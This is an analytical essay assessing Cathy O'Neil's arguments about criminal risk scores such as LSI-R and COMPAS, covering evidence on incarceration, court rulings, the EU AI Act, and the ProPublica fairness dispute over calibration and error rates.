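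The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac provide evidence for the first step, which O'Neil left largely unsupported. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, they studied Virginia, where judges see a risk score for people convicted of certain nonviolent felonies. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones. Virginia uses its own score rather than the LSI-R, but the study shows that judges can respond to such scores.

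O'Neil's next step relies on the Harris County study. In *The Criminal and Labor Market Impacts of Incarceration*, Mueller-Smith (2015) used the county's random assignment of cases to courtrooms, which for years was done with a bingo ball roller. Some courtrooms are harsher than others, so similar defendants get different sentences by chance. Among people charged with felonies, each extra year inside raised the chance of a new charge after release by 5.6 percentage points per quarter. This offset the crimes that prison had prevented by locking them up. The estimate is for borderline defendants, whom a more lenient courtroom might have spared, and Mueller-Smith urges caution in applying it outside Texas, which is unusually quick to imprison people.

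That caution was justified. In 2022, the criminologists Charles Loeffler and Daniel Nagin reviewed studies that used random assignment to judges, as Mueller-Smith's did, or sharp cut-offs in sentencing rules. Most found that imprisonment after conviction had little effect on reoffending. A few found increases, mostly where prisons put little emphasis on rehabilitation, and a few found decreases, mostly where prisons emphasised it. Manudeep Bhuller and colleagues (2020) found that prison in Norway cut the chance of reoffending within five years by 29 percentage points.

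The evidence on employment is mixed too. Mueller-Smith found that each additional year of incarceration lowered later employment by 3.6 percentage points, while *Incarceration results in drops in short-term economic activity* (2023) reports that the long-run effects are limited.

O'Neil's loop therefore depends on how the prison affects reoffending. It could operate in a system like Harris County's, but in Norway people with high scores would go to prison, reoffend less and make the score look wrong. Her argument may be strongest for bail, which she discusses less, because Loeffler and Nagin report that most studies of pretrial detention find that it increases later offending.

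All this supports Julian Sanchez's reply in Cato Unbound that the fault lies with prison, not the score. However, his remedy of shorter sentences for everyone doesn't address who gets the longest ones. If prison makes people more likely to offend, sentencing by a score that leads to longer terms for poor defendants concentrates the harm on them, even when the average sentence is falling.

### Do courts do better with scores?

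In December 2016 O'Neil told the Los Angeles Times that nobody knew whether the justice system was better off with or without recidivism scores. Researchers have since partly answered the question.

In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use them less over time. Age is part of the explanation. Young people get higher scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges tend to be lenient with them, seeing them as less to blame. A lenient judge may predict the risk accurately but think it shouldn't settle the sentence, which is close to O'Neil's position.

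Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score. It uses the person's age, current charge, and record of convictions and missed court dates, with no questions about family or friends. Court staff gave the judge the score in a randomly chosen half of nearly 1,900 cases. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) found that it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or defendants' later behaviour. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) later found that the score's recommendations didn't make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following the algorithm alone would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge.

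New Jersey, Caleb Watney's more hopeful example, doesn't settle the question either. MDRC, a research organisation, found in 2019 that people spent less time in jail after the state's reforms, but the state had also nearly stopped using cash bail, and MDRC evaluated that change and the score together.

On this evidence, the scores have done less good than their supporters hoped, and there is little sign in Dane County of the harm O'Neil feared. But none of these studies tested the LSI-R, her main example, and only Virginia's concerned sentencing, so her question about the LSI-R is still open.

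### From an open question to "unconstitutional"

By 2020 O'Neil treated the question as settled. In a Bloomberg Opinion column, she named the LSI-R as an example of a crime risk score and called such scores "demonstrably unfit for purpose". Her evidence was ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. That is a different tool, so the investigation could not demonstrate that the LSI-R had failed.

The same column proposed a better use for the scores. Governments could work out how much of people's risk scores came from neighbourhood, schooling or mental health, and use this as a starting point for moving money from police and prisons to those problems. This is fairly close to the LSI-R's original purpose, except that it would direct budgets instead of individual treatment. But the LSI-R's points would be a poor guide to spending. Alcohol and drugs account for up to nine points and money for up to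 two because the designers wrote nine questions on alcohol and drugs and two on money. The totals don't show how much crime each problem causes, or how much of it spending would prevent.

In July 2026 O'Neil told SuperDataScience that judges were still using the scores to lock people up for crimes they "might never commit". She said she still thought the scores were unconstitutional, which leaves little reason for the comparison she had wanted in 2016. Her moral view had changed less than this suggests, since she had already called the practice unjust in her book.

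American courts have not agreed with her. In Malenchik v. State (2010), Indiana's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider LSI-R results alongside other evidence, but not to treat them as a reason in themselves for a harsher sentence. The best-known case, State v. Loomis (2016), concerned COMPAS. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, charges that arose from a drive-by shooting. The judge cited his COMPAS results when sentencing him to six years in prison and five of supervision.

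Loomis argued that he could not check the score because its formula was secret, that group statistics denied him an individualized sentence, and that the score should not have used his sex. Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. According to *Supervising Automated Decisions*, the court held that he had seen enough because he had his own answers and results, and that a score which ignored sex would misclassify both men and women. The court also required a written warning about the scores' limitations and said that a score must not be the deciding factor. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2017.

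The Wisconsin judgment went further in principle, barring judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, which is most of what O'Neil wants. But the court let Loomis's sentence stand because the trial judge said other factors supported it, a justification any judge can give.

O'Neil's claim is therefore a poor description of current American law. People sentenced with the help of a score have been convicted of a crime, and the law has long allowed judges to consider the risk that they will commit another. Her moral point still holds, because a judge who gives five years with the score but would have given four without it is adding a year for a crime the person may never commit.

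European law comes closer to her view. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble lists place of residence, number of children and level of debt as examples of such characteristics, which are similar to the details O'Neil objects to in the LSI-R.

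Even so, the ban might not cover the LSI-R. The word "solely" could exempt a score that also counts convictions. The Act also excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people, and a score that adds up 54 yes-or-no answers may well be one. A law about AI may not cover a flow chart, though O'Neil told SuperDataScience that a flow chart could be as terrifying as any advanced algorithm.

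## Where did O'Neil stand in the 2016 dispute over COMPAS and fairness?

ProPublica published its study of COMPAS in May 2016, a few months before O'Neil's book came out. COMPAS is a commercial score, made by Northpointe (now Equivant), that rates defendants' risk from 1 to 10. The reporters wanted to know whether the score made the same mistakes about black and white people. They chose Broward County, Florida, where officials use it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained the scores for 2013 and 2014, kept those given before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth.

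The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. They treated any score of 5 or more as high risk, although Northpointe calls 5 to 7 "medium". Their main comparison covered 7,214 people, including these black and white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
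| High risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrest rate among those labelled high risk | 63% | 59% |

Of the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had been labelled high risk, a false positive rate of 45 per cent. Counting only scores of 8 and above as high risk lowers the rate to 16 per cent for black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants, but increases the ratio between them.

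Nobody scored after March 2014 could have two full years of follow-up records, but *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had dropped such people only if they had no new arrest. This error raised the overall rearrest rate from about 36 to 45 per cent but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates.

Northpointe replied by citing the last row of the table, where a high-risk label meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. The company therefore considered the score fair. In *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) analysed about 5,000 of the defendants and found that this held at each of the ten scores. Among people who scored 7, 60 per cent of white defendants and 61 per cent of black defendants reoffended. This property is called calibration. ProPublica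 was asking for error-rate balance, meaning equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across the two groups.

### Why both sides could be right

Suppose a risk score is equally reliable for two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, police rearrest 60 per cent of those labelled high risk and 30 per cent of those labelled low risk. The only difference is that 600 people in group A get the high-risk label and 300 in group B.

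| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, rearrested | 360 | 180 |
| High risk, not rearrested | 240 | 120 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 120 | 210 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 280 | 490 |
| False positive rate | 240 of 520 = 46% | 120 of 610 = 20% |
| False negative rate | 120 of 480 = 25% | 210 of 390 = 54% |

These rates are close to Broward's, though nobody has tampered with the score. Northpointe's test divides the 240 false positives in group A by the 600 people labelled high risk, while ProPublica's divides them by the 520 people with no new arrest. Group A has more false positives because more of its members get the label, and it has fewer people without a new arrest to divide them by.

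Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relationship into a formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If people labelled high risk are rearrested at the same rate in two groups, but the groups have different base rates of rearrest, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both be the same. In Broward, the base rate was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

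Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores expressed as probabilities. They required calibration within each group, and equal average scores across groups both for people who are later rearrested and for people who aren't. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof applies equally to human judges.

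Error rates can still be made equal by giving up calibration. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, published that December, reports that Chouldechova reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. The rearrest rate among black defendants labelled high risk then rose from 63 to 69 per cent, while the white figure stayed at 59. The rate rose because black defendants now needed a higher score to be labelled high risk. By her formula, about half of the black defendants who were later rearrested would now have been labelled low risk, up from 28 per cent. Broward officials said they had changed nothing.

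### O'Neil's answers, May 2016 to January 2017

O'Neil sided with ProPublica the day after its story appeared. mathbabe's *ProPublica report* (2016) calls the study a triumph for people like her, who had worried about this kind of bias without "hard proof". She added that her forthcoming book gave several reasons to expect "this exact result", which claims too much. Her arguments about policing and poverty explain why black defendants might get higher scores, but a calibrated score produces unequal error rates whenever base rates differ, whatever caused the difference. The study proved that a disparity existed but did not establish its cause.

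The first commenter, Ben, used an example to point out the problem. He asked readers to suppose that Italians have a 90 per cent chance of eating pasta in a given week and Germans 30 per cent. An Italian who eats none was still likely to eat some, so the algorithm is not at fault for predicting it. O'Neil replied a minute later that the real question was "whether we are all equal in front of the law", and whether justice was being served.

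Ben was right about the statistics, and O'Neil was right that they don't settle what a court owes a defendant. But her answer doesn't favour ProPublica's measure over Northpointe's, because both sides can appeal to equality before the law. Corbett-Davies and colleagues thought giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky black defendants would violate equal treatment.

Another commenter gave her a better argument. In his invented example, half the people in each racial group are habitual criminals, but black people earn less, and the score labels everyone below a certain income high risk. Law-abiding black people are then twice as likely as law-abiding white people to get the label. Unequal error rates can therefore come from a score that penalises poverty. Such a score would also fail Northpointe's test, since 60 per cent of the black people it labels high risk are criminals,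 against 67 per cent of the white people. In Broward, the black defendants labelled high risk had a slightly higher reoffending rate than the white ones, so if the arrest records are sound, COMPAS was not overrating black defendants in this way.

By October O'Neil had incorporated some of the criticism. *ProPublica report* (2016), a revised version of the post published on the site of her new firm, ORCAA, changes "racist" in the title to "racially biased". She now describes the study as setting "a standard" for such analysis instead of "the standard". In a new paragraph, she concedes that designers of these scores normally aim for calibration, not equal false positives and false negatives, though she says there are plenty of reasons that "might not be ideal".

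However, she loosely described calibration as making the share of each race labelled high risk reflect that race's rate of reoffending. COMPAS arguably fails that test. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that 58 per cent of black defendants were labelled medium or high risk and 52 per cent reoffended, compared with 33 and 39 per cent of white defendants. Calibration usually means that defendants with the same score reoffend at the same rate regardless of race, and COMPAS came close to achieving that.

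In December she stopped treating either measure as the answer. She told the Los Angeles Times that ProPublica's work was an audit but not a "full-blown" one, because it had not examined closely enough what different stakeholders wanted. Police care about catching people who will offend again, and civil rights activists care that black men are not imprisoned longer because they are black. She wanted the two sides to weigh the chance of freeing someone who commits another crime against the chance of jailing someone who would not have committed one. In an interview with the Python Software Foundation the next month, she complained that when courts use such scores in sentencing, only law enforcement's interest counts.

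This is her most defensible position in the dispute, and later writers have come close to it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes from the impossibility results that practitioners have to choose between ethical trade-offs for each use. But the conversation she proposes would settle less than she implies. If police and activists agreed that one wrongful detention is as bad as three missed offenders, they would know where to set the cut-off. They would still have to decide whether it should be the same for both races, which is what ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about.

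### Demographic parity and biased arrests

In January 2017 O'Neil used a third measure in a mathbabe post, *Recidivism risk algorithms are inherently discriminatory*. She was responding to an "unsurprising article" that readers had sent her, apparently ProPublica's December story on the impossibility results. To explain why it didn't surprise her, she cited a 2011 paper by the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders. They define discrimination as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable treatment. If 50 per cent of white people and 30 per cent of black people are rated low risk, the score is 0.20. By this measure ProPublica's counts give about 0.24.

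A discrimination score of zero is demographic parity. It does not depend on who is later rearrested, so it differs from both measures in the 2016 dispute. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly distinguished it from their own conditions, and Chouldechova thought it hard to justify for recidivism scores.

O'Neil's trade-off also differs from theirs. She wrote that a designer who reduces discrimination must expect to lose some accuracy, usually a fraction of a percentage point for each point of discrimination removed. The worked example fits this pattern. Suppose officials moved 150 randomly chosen people in group A from high to low risk and 150 in group B from low to high, so that each group had 450 people labelled high risk. Discrimination would fall from 0.30 to zero, and the share of correct labels would fall from 65.5 to 61 per cent. The false positive rates would be nearly equal, at 35 and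 37 per cent. The scores would no longer be calibrated, because a high-risk label would mean a 60 per cent chance of rearrest in group A and 50 per cent in group B.

*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) distinguishes the conflict between accuracy and fairness from the conflict between different kinds of fairness. O'Neil wrote about the first, while the article she was apparently answering was about the second. She also assumed that the historical data were biased, but the impossibility results don't depend on that assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues' proof holds even if the score uses each person's true probability of rearrest. Removing bias from the data would not resolve the conflict between kinds of fairness unless it also made the base rates equal.

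However, her assumption about bias strengthens her case in another way. In a footnote, she repeats that black neighbourhoods are policed more heavily. If this makes black people more likely to be arrested for a given crime, calibration to rearrest is weaker evidence of fairness.

In the worked example, suppose police catch 80 per cent of the people who reoffend in group A but only 65 per cent in group B, whatever their scores. The groups would then have reoffended at the same rate, with 600 reoffenders in each, even though police rearrested 480 people in group A and 390 in group B. A high-risk label would mean a 75 per cent chance of reoffending in group A and 92 per cent in group B. The score would still pass Northpointe's test perfectly, but it would overrate group A's risk relative to group B's.

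Nobody knows the real catch rates. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes in 2015, so the rates could differ a lot by race. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that the bias is very hard to measure and depends heavily on the type of crime and the place.

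ProPublica's data give one reason to doubt that discretionary policing explains the whole gap. If it did, the gap should shrink for violent crime, where officers have less choice about whom to arrest. But in the sample used for the violence score, 14 per cent of black defendants and 9 per cent of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence, a larger ratio than for arrests in general. Violent arrests can be biased too, so this is suggestive at best, but it doesn't fit an explanation based mainly on drugs and public drinking.

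O'Neil's argument also leaves the remedy unclear. Demographic parity would be the right correction only if police attention accounted for the entire difference between the groups. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), agrees that arrest is a poor proxy for crime, but argues that adjusting a score towards a preferred result without knowing the true offending rates merely distorts the "predictive mirror". She concludes that if no fair record of serious crime exists, courts have no basis for predicting it. This conclusion supports O'Neil's later wish to end the use of these scores in sentencing more than it supports her 2017 measure.

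Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, address the other half of her argument, the loss of accuracy. Using causal methods on ProPublica's data, they find racial bias in the records and more of it in the predictions of models like COMPAS. They argue that making such models fairer need not reduce the accuracy that matters, because accuracy is usually measured by agreement with biased arrests. O'Neil could use this to argue that the trade-off she describes is partly an illusion. But Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes. Without those, they can show that the usual estimate of the loss of accuracy is unreliable, but not that there is no loss.

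### Do unequal false positive rates matter?

The philosopher Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines a teacher grading two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 in section 2, four wrongly, so 80 per cent of her Bs are correct in each section. But 10 per cent of the A papers in section 1 get a B, compared with 40 per cent in section 2.

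Filbert, a student in section 2 whose A paper got a B, complains that his section was treated unfairly. Long replies that Filbert was graded wrongly but has no reason to wish he had been in the other section, where a B was just as likely to be wrong. Long argues that a group has no complaint of unfairness if none of its members has reason to prefer being in the other group. He adds that equalising false positive rates can hurt the people it is supposed to help. If a county gave cash to everyone at high risk of rearrest, equalising the rates would require a higher risk threshold for black recipients.

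Defenders of error-rate measures focus on the people harmed by the mistakes. The computer scientist Nathan Srebro told ProPublica that without equal error rates, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, connect the idea to horizontal equity, the principle that people who are alike in the relevant respect should be treated alike. On this view, people who will stay out of trouble should get the same score on average, whatever their race.

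However, a judge cannot tell at the time which defendants those are. Long makes this point, and it seems decisive against equal error rates as a general rule. But his example assumes that Filbert would hand in the same paper in either section, whereas a black defendant might have had fewer arrests on his record, and so a lower score, if he had been white. That gives him a reason to prefer the other group, and O'Neil gives the same reason in her footnote about policing. Long largely accepts this, granting that if judges read COMPAS scores as the risk of reoffending instead of rearrest, the scores are probably miscalibrated and need correcting.

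COMPAS's treatment of women is a hard case for anyone who judges fairness by error rates alone. In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), Allen Downey compared men and women in the Broward data. Their false positive rates were almost identical, at about 32 per cent, and their false negative rates were close, at 37 per cent for men and 39 per cent for women. Yet 64 per cent of the men labelled high risk had a new charge, compared with 51 per cent of the women. COMPAS therefore passes ProPublica's test when men and women are compared, but it gives women scores one or two points higher than men with the same risk, which few people would call fair.

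Elzayn and Goldin's main result suggests that making scores more accurate could ease the conflict. For scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, they measure how far each score departs from calibration within groups and from error balance. With suitable weights, the two departures always add up to the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups are spread between people who are rearrested and people who aren't. In the worked example, the total is about 0.22 × 0.09, or 0.02, all of it error imbalance because the score is calibrated in both groups. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only turn one kind of unfairness into the other, but a more accurate score reduces the total. O'Neil's trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity can still hold, because parity is not part of that total.

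### From error rates to longer sentences

O'Neil wrote in posts of May and October 2016 that people with high scores tend to get longer prison terms, and in her 2020 Bloomberg column she inferred longer sentences from ProPublica's findings. The Broward data cannot support that inference, because the scores date from before trial and ProPublica compared them with later arrests, not with sentences. A high score might lead to a longer sentence indirectly, for instance if detention before trial pushes someone to plead guilty, but ProPublica didn't measure that either.

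Chouldechova calculated hypothetical sentences for the Broward defendants from these scores, using invented rules based on Pennsylvania's sentencing ranges. One rule gave the maximum sentence to everyone labelled high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Under this rule, the gap in average sentence between black and white defendants who are not rearrested equals the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. With ProPublica's rates, if the high-risk label added a year, black defendants who were not rearrested would get sentences about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who were not rearrested.

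Real judges don't follow such a rule. In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2020), Chouldechova points out that algorithms inform decisions about people but do not make them. The Virginia study makes O'Neil's inference plausible, but testing it for COMPAS would require the sentences judges actually imposed and a good estimate of what the same judges would have imposed without the scores.
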